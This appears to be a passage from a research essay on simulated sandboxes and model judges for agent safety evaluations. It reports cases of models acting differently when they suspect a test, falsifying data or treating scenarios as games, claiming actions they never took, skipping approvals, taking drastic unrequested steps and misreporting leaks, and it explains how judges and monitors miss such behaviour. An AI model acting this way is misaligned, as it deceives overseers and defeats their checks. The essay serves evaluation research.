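Williams and colleagues ran a similar test on simulated tool replies. They wanted to know how a new model would behave in OpenAI employees' coding sessions without letting it act on live systems. They used about 120,000 sessions with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and had the complete code for each. GPT-5.4 wrote the tool replies and could draw on four kinds of added context.

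The emulator had the record of the original session, so it could give a repeated call the same reply, including failures such as a dropped connection. It also had the codebase as it stood at the time, in a container where it could run commands. It could search a database of tool calls and replies from other sessions, and it had read-only access to network services.

A discriminator based on GPT-5.4 was given a session's history and two versions of its last turn, one real and one simulated. It picked the simulated version as the real one 11.6% of the time without the added context and 49.5% of the time with all of it. Each kind of context appeared to raise the rate on its own.

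Much of this improvement came from giving the emulator facts it would otherwise have to guess. If it runs a command in the container and returns the output, the language model doesn't have to predict anything. The result is good evidence that a company with complete records can produce convincing tool replies, but it doesn't show that an emulator like ToolEmu's could do so without those records, which an outside evaluator will rarely have.

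The researchers also tuned the simulator against the discriminator. Over eight rounds, AI agents alternately rewrote the simulator's prompt to fool the discriminator more often and the discriminator's prompt to catch the simulator. Improving both sides is better than tuning against a fixed opponent, but the simulator still had several chances to adapt to this discriminator. Oreskes and colleagues raised the same objection to developers adjusting a simulation until it fits the data they had held back. A different model, or engineers who use the tools every day, would be a more independent test.

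GPT-5.4 was the agent in the real turns and GPT-5.5 in the simulated ones, which made the test harder to pass because the discriminator could also look for differences between the two agents.

Comparing only the last turn made the simulation harder to detect. Suppose the discriminator finds an obvious sign of simulation in 1% of simulated turns and otherwise guesses. The simulator's win rate for a single turn is then 0.99 × 50%, or 49.5%. If a model simulates all 30 turns of a run and the signs occur independently, the win rate for the whole run is 0.99³⁰ × 50%, or about 37%. For 100 turns it is about 18%. In practice it could fall faster, because simulated turns can also contradict each other.

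An average near 50% can also hide a problem in the cases that matter most. If risky and routine actions were equally common, a discriminator would score exactly 50% if it recognized every simulated turn with a risky action and mistook every routine one for real. Calculating the win rate separately for turns with risky actions would reveal this.

### Why passing is weak evidence

Passing a Turing test is better evidence of accuracy for a traffic simulation than for a language model simulating a tool. Traffic simulations aren't built to fool people, so realistic output is some evidence that their rules are right. A language model is trained to produce likely text, so it can write a plausible reply without an accurate model of how the tool works.

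In the storage case, a reply that invents a recycle bin for the finance backup looks real because many storage services have one. If the model that wrote the reply is also the discriminator, it will probably classify the reply as real. It might also classify the real service's reply as fake because that reply doesn't mention a recycle bin.

Wang and colleagues found a similar problem in the simulator that worked only from the tools' documentation. It tended to return generic error messages instead of the real server's specific codes and formats. Someone who had never used the server could easily accept such a message, even when the real tool would have carried out the call. The discriminator also sees only the transcript, so it can't detect a wrong stored state behind a correct-looking reply until a later reply reveals it.

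A high win rate supports the narrower claim that a model about as capable as the discriminator would have trouble recognizing the test from the transcript. The discriminator's task is in one way easier than the agent's, because the discriminator knows that one of the two transcripts is a test and can compare them. Ahlqvist and colleagues therefore treat a model's ability to tell tests from deployment when asked as close to an upper bound on its evaluation awareness. To check whether the tool replies are accurate, an evaluator still has to compare them with the output of real software.

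### What a failed test is good for

The best argument for running these comparisons is that developers can learn from a failure what to fix. Critique refinement depends on this. With Sonnet 4.6, sixteen rounds of criticism and revision raised the win rate from 9% to 34%, because the auditor received specific complaints it could act on. Having the auditor write up to eight drafts per turn and keeping the most realistic one barely raised the win rate.

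Not every cue that reveals a simulation affects safety results. A discriminator may recognize a simulated session by its unusually tidy code, but the agent might behave the same way with messier code. A planted password or an implausibly insistent user is more serious because it could change what the agent does. Developers should fix such cues first, even if making the code messier would raise the win rate more.

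The most recent fix addresses contrived openings. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), the auditor starts from a real, harmless, public coding session instead of inventing a project and its history. Anthropic has done something similar with selected internal Claude Code sessions. The agent's starting history then contains no simulated replies, but any tool reply that a model writes after that point can still be wrong.

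## What happens when the agent suspects a test

An agent in a simulated sandbox may recognize the test and act differently because of it. Simulation scientists rarely have to consider this possibility, because what they study is usually part of the simulation. The cars in the Blacksburg traffic simulation, for example, could not notice that the intersection was fake and drive more carefully as a result. In a simulated sandbox, only the surroundings are simulated, and the agent is the same one that people will use.

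Suspecting a test can make an agent look safer or more dangerous than it is. The storage agent, for example, might reason that someone planted the unopened finance backup to see whether the agent would delete it, and so ask the office manager first. In a real office, it might have deleted the folder without asking. It might also reason that the files are imaginary, and delete them because doing so harms nobody.

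### Three measures of awareness

Nobody can directly observe whether a model believes it is in a test, so researchers measure three related things.

One measure is detection when asked, in which researchers give a finished trajectory to a fresh copy of the model and ask whether it comes from a test or from real use. The answer shows whether the model can tell the difference, but not whether the agent considered this while it was working.

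Another measure is whether the agent states its awareness in its reasoning. Current models usually write out a chain of thought before they act, and a monitoring model searches this text for remarks such as "this is probably an evaluation". The monitor misses any agent that recognizes the test without writing it down, so Ahlqvist and colleagues treat stated awareness as a lower bound on evaluation awareness.

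The broadest measure counts any reasoning about how someone will monitor, grade or reward the agent's behaviour, whether or not the agent thinks the situation is fake. OpenAI calls this metagaming. In one OpenAI example, a model chooses which answer to give a board by reasoning about what will maximize its final reward, and it uses "reward", "grade" and "score" almost interchangeably. It is hard to tell whether such a model thinks it is being tested or trained. But an agent that behaves well because it expects a grader may behave worse when it expects none.

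### GPT-5.2 in tests and in real use

Williams and colleagues applied all three measures to GPT-5.2. They compared real ChatGPT conversations with traditional tests, including a mathematics competition, coding benchmarks, and alignment tests for scheming or reward hacking. GPT-5.2 was the agent throughout, and separate copies of it served as the detector and monitor.

| Measure | Traditional tests | Real conversations |
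|---|---|---|
| Detection when asked | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Awareness stated in reasoning | 1.20–26.80% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| Reasoning about oversight | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |

The ranges cover different groups of tests. In its reasoning, the detector mostly cited obvious signs of format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Some of this recognition is harmless, since a competition problem is openly a test and a model has little reason to solve it differently after recognizing it as one. Recognition also happens outside simulated sandboxes, since the set included coding benchmarks built from real software projects.

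The alignment tests are more worrying because GPT-5.2 reasoned about oversight in 62–76% of samples. The monitors were also more likely than in replayed conversations to judge that this reasoning had affected its behavior. Stated awareness of being tested was at least 67 times as common as in real use.

Williams and colleagues also replayed real conversations, with GPT-5.2 writing a new response to the user's latest message. All three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use, far closer than in any of the traditional tests, so detection when asked, for instance, was at most about 14%. But each replay produced only one new response, so a model had much less chance to notice something odd than in a 30-turn audit.

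Models also mistake real use for a test. The detector misclassified 5.38% of real conversations, mostly ones in which people were informally trying out the model's abilities or wanted help with schoolwork. Kissane and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 the opening messages of real conversations in which users had asked for something harmful. The models wrote in about 1% of their responses that they might be in a test. GPT-5.2's rate across all conversations was much lower, at 0.018%, although the difference between the models may explain part of the gap.

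### How recognition changes the failure rate

Let *q*ₛ be the share of sandbox runs that the agent takes for a test, *f*ₜ its failure rate in those runs, and *f*ᵣ its failure rate when it takes the situation for real. The sandbox then reports a failure rate of

*S* = *q*ₛ*f*ₜ + (1 − *q*ₛ)*f*ᵣ.

Suppose an agent recognizes 80% of sandbox runs as tests, and it fails in 1% of those runs and 10% of the others. Its measured failure rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10%, or 2.8%. If the agent mistakes only 5% of deployment situations for tests and the two failure rates stay the same, its failure rate in deployment is 0.05 × 1% + 0.95 × 10%, or about 9.6%, which is more than three times the measured rate.

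Subtracting the deployment failure rate *F* from *S* gives the size of the error:

*S* − *F* = (*q*ₛ − *q*)(*f*ₜ − *f*ᵣ).

An agent that recognizes every test can still produce an accurate failure rate if it behaves the same way whether or not it suspects a test, because the second bracket is then zero. If it behaves worse when it suspects a test, the error changes sign. With the two failure rates in the example swapped, the failure rate measured in the sandbox is 8.2%, but the agent fails only about 1.5% of the time in deployment.

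*q* should be measured in risky situations, because those are what a safety test covers and what models are most likely to mistake for tests in real use. In the original example, if the agent mistook half of the risky situations in deployment for tests, its failure rate in them would be 5.5%, not 9.6%. Using an average over ordinary conversations for *q*, such as the 5.38% for GPT-5.2, could therefore make the error look larger than it is.

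The formula also assumes that recognized and unrecognized runs differ only in what the agent believes, but their scenarios may differ too. A crude request to build a weapon is easy to recognize as a test and also easy to refuse, so an agent could fail less often in recognized runs even if recognizing the test had no effect on its behaviour. To find out whether awareness changes behaviour, researchers have to vary the agent's awareness while keeping the scenario the same.

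### Suppressing awareness inside Claude models

Researchers can steer a model by finding a pattern in its internal activity that is linked to some concept, then strengthening or weakening that pattern while the model runs. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes a steering experiment from Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers chose patterns that had become much more prominent during alignment training, many of them associated with fake or suspicious content. When they suppressed some of these patterns, the model said much less often that it was being tested, and it misbehaved more.

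Google DeepMind's *models may behave worse when eval aware* cites similar evidence from a Claude Opus system card. That model misbehaved less when it stated that it was being tested, and misbehaved more when steering reduced such statements.

This is the best available evidence that evaluation awareness makes Claude models behave better in tests, and so that their measured failure rates are too low. But the experiment may overstate the effect, because a pattern linked to suspicious content may do more than detect tests. An agent also needs suspicion to spot a forged invoice or a user who lies about having permission. If steering weakens that caution too, the agent may misbehave more for reasons unrelated to evaluation awareness.

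### When the agent takes the test for a game

Awareness of a test does not always improve an agent's behaviour, and Gemini 3.1 Pro is an example. Google DeepMind ran the model in three public test environments. In the first, it has to bring a clinic's patient records to 100% completeness before an audit, although some of the data are missing. In the second, it has 15 attempts to guess a number between 1 and 1,024, with hints that are wrong 30% of the time, but it could also open the file that contains the answer. In the third, it learns from emails that the executive who is about to wipe it is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail.

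A judge model read Gemini's full reasoning and marked the runs in which Gemini clearly considered the situation simulated or fictional. Gemini acted unethically almost as often in those runs as it did overall, but the rate varied widely with what it took the situation to be. It acted unethically less often than usual when it suspected a trap or a safety test, and more often when it thought it was solving a puzzle or playing along in a simulation without consequences. In its reasoning, Gemini often called the scenario a "CTF" ("capture the flag"), a security contest that people win by breaking into computer systems.

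Gemini sometimes mixed these interpretations. In one run, it described the scenario as a classic test of AI ethics, raised the possibility of a trap, and then falsified the data anyway while praising the "incredibly clever puzzle".

Unethical actions can make sense if an agent believes its task is a puzzle, because the intended solution to a puzzle is often unconventional. Google DeepMind compares this to people doing things in a game or a play that would be wrong elsewhere. But this only partly excuses the agent, since real work can also look like a puzzle. An agent that has to free 300 gigabytes on a nearly full disk by evening might think deleting the finance backup is the trick solution.

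The study doesn't prove that Gemini's interpretation caused its behaviour. Gemini might have chosen an action for some other reason and added the talk of puzzles afterwards. Google DeepMind thinks Gemini is unlikely to have made up an excuse deliberately, because most tests score only what the model does. Relatively few runs fell into the trap and simulation categories, so the results for those categories are less certain. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 reliably refused to act unethically in the same environments, though Google DeepMind has seen behaviour like Gemini's in at least one other model, Kimi K2.5.

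If suspecting a test can make the same agent fail either less or more often, its failure rate in a sandbox is neither a lower nor an upper limit on its rate in deployment. Suppose an agent suspects a trap in 40% of runs and fails in 1% of them, thinks it is in a game in another 40% and fails in 19% of those, and suspects nothing in the rest and fails in 10% of them. Its overall failure rate is 10%, the same as if it had never suspected anything. That match is a coincidence, and a small change in the scenarios could raise or lower the sandbox rate.

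### What happens when tests become more realistic

Researchers can also make the test more realistic so that the agent is less likely to suspect it. The results so far are mixed, partly because changes that make a test more realistic often alter it in other ways too.

The realism fixes in Petri 2.0 roughly halved how often Claude models said they suspected a test. Misaligned behaviour stayed broadly similar for most of the ten models Anthropic tested, though several took fewer drastic steps on their own initiative. Anthropic read the transcripts and found that some models never noticed the opportunity to misbehave, because the new versions put it later in the conversation and surrounded it with mundane material. The drop therefore doesn't show that the models had earlier taken drastic steps because they thought the scenario was fake.

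Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not cheat significantly more or less often in Kissane and colleagues' more realistic coding audits, but with 50 audits per condition, the study could easily have missed a change of ten percentage points. The older Claude Sonnet 3.7, which was known for cheating, cheated slightly more often in the more realistic audits, though the uncertainty was large.

Another reason the unchanged rate does not prove that awareness has no effect is that, as Kissane and colleagues suggest, a model might change its behaviour only when it is more than 99% sure which situation it is in. If an agent cheats only when it is that sure nobody is testing it, a much more realistic test that raised that confidence from 5% to 40% would not change the cheating rate.

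Changes were larger with critique refinement. In one experiment, Ahlqvist and colleagues put every message through eleven rounds of criticism and revision. The table gives average scores from a judge model, converted to a scale from 0 to 100. The concern score measures misaligned behaviour in general.

| Agent's model | Stated awareness, ordinary Petri | Stated awareness, refined | Concern, ordinary Petri | Concern, refined |
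|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24 | 2 | 23 | 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 2 | 10 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19 | under 1 | 14 | 16 |

These results fit the steering experiments, since Claude models talked less about tests and misbehaved more. However, the two changes weren't closely linked. Opus 4.7 lost nearly all of its stated awareness, but its concern score rose by an amount that could be due to chance.

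In the main experiment, which used fewer rounds, concern rose for Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash and fell for GPT-5.5. The transcripts suggest that the results diverged because the refined audits became longer, more gradual and less blatant for every model, and the models responded differently to that kind of situation. This explanation fits the transcripts better than the idea that the first three had been behaving well because they suspected a test and GPT-5.5 had been treating the tests as a game.

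Much of GPT-5.5's misbehaviour in the ordinary audits consisted of drastic actions nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator. It took them when it had documents proving wrongdoing, a blunt order to stand down and no human it could reach. The refined audits never combined these conditions, and GPT-5.5 raised its concerns inside the organization instead. In the ordinary audits, it had also complied with crude harmful requests more than the other models did, and refinement removed those requests. GPT-5.5 rarely said it was being tested even in the ordinary audits, so a drop in such statements can hardly explain the change in its behaviour.

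Sonnet 4.6 refused openly harmful requests in ordinary audits. When the refined audits placed the same harm inside routine work for a believable employer, or built up to it slowly, the model more often went along, in many cases after noting the problem in its reasoning. Opus 4.8 more often gave in to a sympathetic user who disagreed with it in the refined audits. In long tasks, it also reported actions it had not performed and skipped approval steps, which the shorter ordinary audits had given it less opportunity to do.

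These findings about the agents are useful, perhaps more so than the original scores, because real users seldom announce that they are about to cause harm. But the findings don't show how much of the difference came from the agents' awareness of being tested. A cleaner comparison would keep the request, the length and the available actions the same and vary only the signs that the setting is simulated.

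Research on Gemini agents at Google DeepMind has the same difficulty. Ahlqvist and colleagues cite Gram, an auditing framework similar to Petri, in which more realistic environments and fewer nudges to misbehave brought measured sabotage close to zero. Either change alone could explain the drop. In *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity*, Krakovna, Lindner and Ho (2026) placed opportunities to scheme in coding tasks within Google's research codebases. Gemini models schemed only when additions to the prompt gave them a hidden goal or encouraged them to pursue goals or think about their own situation. The models rarely suspected a test, and when they did, the same additions had usually triggered the suspicion.

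More realism also costs money that an evaluator could spend looking for failures. Ahlqvist and colleagues gave ordinary Petri a budget similar to the refined audit's, for up to 235 turns across several versions of each conversation. The worst version was more concerning than the refined audit but much less realistic. They think the longer search is better for finding misbehaviour in current models, because they believe these models rarely game evaluations. They prefer refinement if an evaluator fears that a model is hiding something.

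### Awareness that the agent never puts into words

An evaluator can nearly eliminate an agent's stated awareness of a test without making the test hard to recognize. After eleven rounds of refining the audits, Opus 4.7 almost never mentioned being tested, but it still identified the audit 89% of the time when asked to compare the refined audits with real transcripts. It may seldom think about whether it is being tested unless someone asks, or it may recognize the test and not write that down. Neither stated awareness nor detection when asked can distinguish these possibilities, which have very different implications.

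Discarding the runs in which the agent voices suspicion is therefore a poor correction. In the earlier example, the agent recognized 80% of the runs as tests. Suppose it says so in only a quarter of those, or 20% of all runs. It silently recognized three quarters of the remaining runs, so their combined failure rate is 0.75 × 1% + 0.25 × 10%, or about 3.3%. That is barely closer to the true 9.6% than the original 2.8%.

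If the agent recognizes nearly every run as a test, the sandbox provides almost no evidence about its behaviour when it suspects nothing. When asked, GPT-5.2 identified traditional tests about 99% of the time. If an agent recognized 99% of sandbox runs and failed in all the rest, those failures would add only one percentage point to the reported failure rate. This matters most for the claim that failures do not occur, because an evaluator would see a low rate whether or not the agent fails when it suspects nothing.

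Developers have begun to look in the model's internal activity for unspoken awareness of being tested. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports significant rates of evaluation awareness and of reasoning about being graded, which the model does not always put into words. It also found that awareness of a grader increased during training and was lower in deployment settings. These methods can detect awareness that a reader of the transcript would miss, but researchers have to decide which internal patterns count as awareness, and they have no independent record of what the model believes to check against.

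Written reasoning may also become less reliable. Claude Sonnet 5 stated that it was aware of being tested significantly more often than earlier models did, according to Anthropic's system card, so a low rate in another model could mean that it notices tests less often or just doesn't mention them as much. Claude Mythos 5.1 is among the models best able to control what appears in their reasoning, which Anthropic takes as weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor. Outside evaluators often see only a summary of the reasoning, or none of it. In Ahlqvist and colleagues' experiments, some of the GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash transcripts had no readable reasoning.

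The monitors have had only limited checks. Ahlqvist and colleagues compared their judge of stated test awareness with human labels on 65 transcripts, but at least one version of the judge had already flagged each transcript. The comparison can show how often the judge raises a false alarm, but it gives little evidence of how often all versions miss a remark that a person would have caught.

Steering is still useful despite its side effects, but more for some results than others. Google DeepMind points out that misbehaviour is worth reporting if an agent behaves perfectly in a test and then misbehaves when researchers suppress its awareness of the test, even though the steering may have caused it. If an agent misbehaves because it thinks it is in a contest, and steering makes it behave well, the improvement is only weak evidence that it would behave well in deployment.

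## How the judge's mistakes change the measured failure rate

Even if an agent behaves in the sandbox exactly as it would in real use, the reported failure rate can be wrong because the judge mislabels some runs. Two numbers describe the judge's errors, as they do for a medical screening test. Sensitivity is the share of unsafe runs the judge labels unsafe, and specificity is the share of safe runs it labels safe.

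### False alarms when failures are rare

Suppose the storage agent fails in 1% of 10,000 runs, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%. The judge flags 90 of the 100 unsafe runs, but it also flags 198 (2%) of the 9,900 safe ones. It therefore reports 288 failures, a rate of 2.88%, and only 31% of the runs it flags are unsafe.

If *θ* is the true failure rate, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity, the judge will on average report a rate of

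*r* = Se × *θ* + (1 − Sp)(1 − *θ*).

When failures are rare, most runs are safe, so a judge that wrongly flags even a small share of them can raise more false alarms than there are real failures. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe this problem at Pinterest, where a language model labels posts that break the site's rules. If 0.1% of what users view breaks a rule and the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of its alarms will be false.

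The same judge overstates failure rates below about 17% and understates higher ones. If the storage agent failed in half of its runs, the judge would report a failure rate of 46%. The judge's errors also make agents look more alike than they are. Two agents with true failure rates of 1% and 2% would get reported rates of 2.88% and 3.76%, so the second would appear to fail about 1.3 times as often as the first when it actually fails twice as often.

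### Correcting the reported rate

An evaluator who knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity can solve the equation for the true rate:

*θ* = (*r* + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

In the example, this is 0.0088 / 0.88, or 1%. Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model judges.

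The evaluator has to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity from runs that people have labelled, and when failures are rare, small errors in those estimates can greatly change the corrected failure rate. If the true specificity is 98% but the evaluator estimates 97%, the corrected rate is −0.1%, which is impossible. If the evaluator estimates 99%, it is 2.1%, about twice the true rate.

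Lee and colleagues give an approximate variance for the corrected rate:

Var(*θ*) = [*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + (1 − *θ*)² Sp(1 − Sp)/*m*₀ + *θ*² Se(1 − Se)/*m*₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)².

*n* is the number of runs that the judge labelled, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of safe and unsafe runs that people also labelled. Running the sandbox more often shrinks only the first term. When failures are rare, most of the remaining uncertainty comes from estimating the judge's specificity. If people have labelled 200 safe runs in the example, the corrected rate has a margin of error of about 2.2 percentage points, even with unlimited sandbox runs. Reducing it to half a percentage point would take about 3,800 labelled safe runs.

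The correction's denominator, Se + Sp − 1, is zero for a judge that guesses at random. If it is close to zero, the correction greatly magnifies any error in the estimates. The correction also can't recover much from a judge that rarely flags anything. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a production judge for agents that handle customer transactions caught only about a fifth of the known defect patterns and reported no defects in one set of conversations. Suppose a safety judge catches 20% of failures and never raises a false alarm. If an agent has a 1% chance of failing on each of 500 runs, there is a 37% chance that the judge will flag nothing, so a report of zero failures is poor evidence that the agent is safe.

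The correction also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates in the test as in the runs that people labelled. The share of unsafe runs may differ between the two sets, so an evaluator can include extra failures in the labelled set, but safe runs must be about as easy to recognize in both. Suppose a second storage agent also fails in 1% of runs, but it often considers a risky deletion before rejecting it, which lowers the judge's specificity to 96%. The judge then flags 4.86% of runs as unsafe. Correcting this with the 98% specificity measured on the first agent gives a failure rate of about 3.3%, more than three times the true rate.

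*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found in real data that a judge's error rates can differ between the models it grades. When judges graded two models' answers to biology exam questions, one judge's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.38 for one model and 0.09 for the other. Using the judge's error rates on one model for both could produce a confident result in favour of the worse model. Dobi and colleagues avoid part of this problem by having people label runs from the same random sample used for the measurement.

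### How well model judges agree with people

Researchers usually report how often a judge and a person give the same label. *LPS-Bench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer, *DailySafe* (2026) tests models in everyday conversations without tools, and *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) tests agents that change through experience.

The largest recent check by public bodies is a joint test by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea, reported in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026). The institutes gave three agents 12 office and customer-service tasks that involved confidential data. The tools were real or purpose-built software, and one language model was both the simulated user and the judge. People then checked about 10% of the runs.

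| Source | Sample that people checked | Agreement between people | Agreement between judge and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | 160 runs | 80.0% | 78.1% with individuals; 85.2% where both people agreed |
| *LPS-Bench* | 216 runs | 97.2% | 96.2% of the 210 runs on which both people agreed |
| Baek and colleagues, Singapore | 408 criteria | Not given | 99.3% |
| Baek and colleagues, Korea | 408 criteria | Not given | 95.6% |
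| *DailySafe* | 300 conversations | Not given | 89.7% |
| *Your Agent May Misevolve*, reward hacking | 40 cases per model | Not given | At least 95% for each model |

These percentages are not directly comparable. The two institutes counted agreement on individual yes-or-no criteria, and one disputed criterion can change the verdict on a whole run. In the Singapore runs, the judge and the human reviewers disagreed on three criteria, but they fully agreed on only 91.7% of the runs. *LPS-Bench* left out the six runs on which people disagreed. Including those runs and counting the judge as wrong on all six would lower its agreement from 96.2% to 93.5%.

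A high agreement rate can also make a poor judge look good. The judge in the storage example is right about 97.9% of the runs, although most of its alarms are false. Because only 1% of those runs are unsafe, a judge that called every run safe would be right 99% of the time. Some researchers therefore report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, so that 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The judge in the example has a kappa of 0.46 when 1% of runs are unsafe and 0.88 when half are. *Chain of Risk* (2026) reports kappas of 0.71 for models' reasoning and 0.74 for their final responses, measured on a balanced sample of 80. The same judge could have a much lower kappa where failures are rare.

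Whether a judge is accurate enough also depends on how often the agent fails. Suppose the judge that Jia and colleagues used had a sensitivity and a specificity of 85%, roughly its agreement with people on undisputed runs. Correcting for its mistakes would lower their average measured failure rate only from 47.1% to about 46%, because missed failures and false alarms would nearly cancel out. But the same judge would report a failure rate of about 16% for an agent that fails in 1% of runs.

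### Which questions judges answer well

Agreement tends to be higher when the judge checks a specific fact. The two institutes wrote five to 15 criteria for each task and worded them as factually as they could. For example, they would ask whether an email disclosed an API key, a code that gives software access to a service, rather than whether it disclosed "sensitive information".

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared three model judges with the majority vote of three people on 200 samples from coding agents. The judges did well on concrete questions, such as whether an agent had damaged its working environment. They struggled to decide whether an agent had followed its instructions, because they had to keep track of every action in a long log.

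A judge can also miss failures that people notice. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026), GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 recorded far fewer safety events than human raters did, with one of the largest gaps on irreversible actions. GPT-5 tended to give agents credit for partial effort and flagged too few risky actions that the user had not confirmed. A judge like this might not record a failure when the storage agent deletes the finance backup, because the agent checked the free space first.

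The judge may be more accurate when it scores fewer dimensions at once. Petri's standard judge scores all its dimensions in one call. Ahlqvist and colleagues used their 65 hand-rated transcripts to test whether it would do better scoring only one, stated awareness of being tested. With Claude Opus 5 as judge, the rank correlation with the human ratings rose from 0.76 when it scored about 40 dimensions together to 0.82 when it scored only this one. Its average score, on a scale from 1 to 10, went from about 1 point too low to 0.15 too low. The researchers therefore changed the judge to score this dimension in a separate call.

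This evidence is useful, but one person did all the rating and could read the judges' justifications, which may have made the human and judge scores more similar. It also covers models' stated awareness of being tested rather than unsafe behaviour. The researchers kept the standard judge for the general concern score because that score summarizes the other dimensions. We can't tell from the human ratings how accurate that score is.

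### Harms that never reach the transcript

A judge that reads only the transcript can't count a harm that the emulator left out, and neither can a human reviewer. Suppose the storage agent deletes a folder of old renderings that also supplies the pictures on a client's website, and the emulator returns only a success message. The judge and a careful person would probably both label the run safe. Both would be wrong, because the same deletion on the real storage service would have removed the pictures from the client's website.

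Comparing the judge with human readers therefore measures how well it finds harms that appear in the transcript, not how well the whole sandbox finds harms that real tools would cause. If the emulator leaves the harm out of 30% of unsafe runs, a judge that catches 90% of the visible failures will catch only 63% of all unsafe runs. Labelling more transcripts can't reveal the harms the emulator left out, because they don't appear in any transcript.

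Simulated text can also give the judge false evidence that an action succeeded. In one of the institutes' runs, an agent said it could not find the details of a flight it had tried to book. The simulated user then confirmed the reservation with a made-up confirmation number, flight times and price. The tools in that test were working software, so the evaluators could check the claim against the booking page. If an emulator had written that page, it might have invented the same confirmation.

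### When the judge needs the agent's reasoning

A judge shown only an agent's actions and messages may be unable to tell a lie from a mistake. In one of Ahlqvist and colleagues' audits, Claude Sonnet 4.6 concluded in its reasoning that a bug report was wrong and the program was correct. It then wrote a public note announcing a "fix" and told the user that the feedback was fair. Without seeing the reasoning, a judge could easily conclude that the agent had believed the report.

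Reasoning can also help a judge check what an agent claims to have done. In the joint test, an agent told a new employee that it had attached a handbook to an email. The judge noticed that the email call contained no attachment and found an earlier passage where the agent had recognized that it could not attach the file.

But good reasoning doesn't make an action safe. Another agent in the test reasoned that it must not tell a customer about the company's internal risk flags, then revealed them in its next message. It later reported that it had kept them private. A judge who gave too much weight to the agent's stated intentions could have called that run safe. Baek and colleagues recommend judging what the agent actually sent, so a judge needs to see the agent's messages as well as its reasoning.

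### When people disagree about what is unsafe

The correction formula assumes that every run has a true label, but people disagree about the label for some runs. The paired reviewers in Jia and colleagues' study disagreed on one run in five, and the judge matched individual reviewers almost as often as they matched each other. In *AURA-Eval* (2026), three people labelled the safety of 84 agent actions and were unanimous on 70. Its developers removed some ambiguous scenarios after this check, which makes the labels more reliable but leaves out situations an agent may face in real use.

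The judge and the human reviewer can disagree about what counts as a test of safety. In one of the two institutes' tasks, an agent had to summarize software issues without revealing secrets in them. It read only the titles and never opened the issues containing the secrets. The judge called this safe, but the human reviewer marked the criterion "not applicable" because the agent had no secret to protect. If evaluators count such runs as safe, an agent can score better by failing early. The institutes therefore excluded these runs and reported how many there were.

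A change in the written safety policy can have an even larger effect, so a failure rate is hard to interpret without knowing which policy the judge applied. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, had five model judges label the same 200 agent runs under a strict policy and a lenient one. The strict version might prohibit any violation, while the lenient one prohibits only clear and significant violations. Switching from the strict policy to the lenient one changed between 32% and 71% of the verdicts, depending on the judge, nearly always from unsafe to safe. The runs came from a pool in which half were ambiguous, compared with about 10% of the original collection, so the effect would probably be smaller on ordinary runs.

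In *AgentBoundary* (2026), people gave exactly the same rating 91.5% of the time for the risk of an agent's tool calls, but only 49.6% of the time for the agent's helpfulness. Disagreement about helpfulness is a particular problem for tests like ToolEmu, which also score it.

### Why evaluators still use model judges

People can't read every transcript when a test produces thousands of long runs. Dobi and colleagues report that model labelling is about 15 times as fast as human review and costs less than a tenth as much, with decisions of comparable quality. Their model labels posts, which are easier to review than agents' trajectories, but the savings could be at least as useful for reviewing agents because their transcripts take so long to read.

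A model judge can also apply the same instructions to every run without getting tired, though its verdicts still vary. When Weng and colleagues repeated an identical prompt at the lowest randomness setting, 0.7% to 6.8% of pairs of verdicts differed. Moving the policy's exceptions to the front, without changing its meaning, altered up to another 9.1%. Such rewording caused no extra changes in the verdicts of GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest judge they tested.

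For rare failures, it is probably best to have the model judge every run and people review the ones it flags. In the storage example, people would read 288 transcripts instead of 10,000 and find 90 real failures. The resulting rate of 0.9% is much closer to the true 1% than the judge's 2.88%. They would also have to check a random sample of the other 9,712 runs for missed failures. Only 10 of those runs are unsafe, so a sample of 1,000 would contain about one unsafe run. A sample of that size is enough to rule out a large number of misses, but not to count them precisely.

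An evaluator can also freeze a judge's model and instructions and use it on transcripts from both pre-release tests and real use after release, as Williams and colleagues did with their graders. If the judge makes the same kinds of errors on both sets, some of them will cancel when the sets are compared. A team of human reviewers is harder to keep unchanged for that long.

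## How far results move when the simulator, prompts or judge change

Evaluators often lack the records to check an emulator against real tools, or the human labels to check a judge. They can still replace one part of the sandbox and see whether the failure rate changes, which is the sensitivity analysis Law recommends for uncertain inputs. If the storage agent fails in 10% of runs with one emulator and 30% with another that seems just as good, the evaluator has no reason to report only one of those figures.

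### What to change

| Part of the sandbox | Example of a change in the storage case |
|---|---|
| Emulator model | A different model writes the file lists and confirmations |
| Emulator's prompt | The prompt also asks for realistic side effects |
| Emulator's sampling temperature (how random its word choices are) | A higher setting makes the invented folders more varied |
| Auditor | In a Petri test, a different model plays the office manager and writes the tool replies |
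| Scenario wording | The manager makes the same request in other words |
| Judge | A different model labels the runs, or the same model follows a reworded policy |
| Agent's software | The agent gets a different system prompt or more time |

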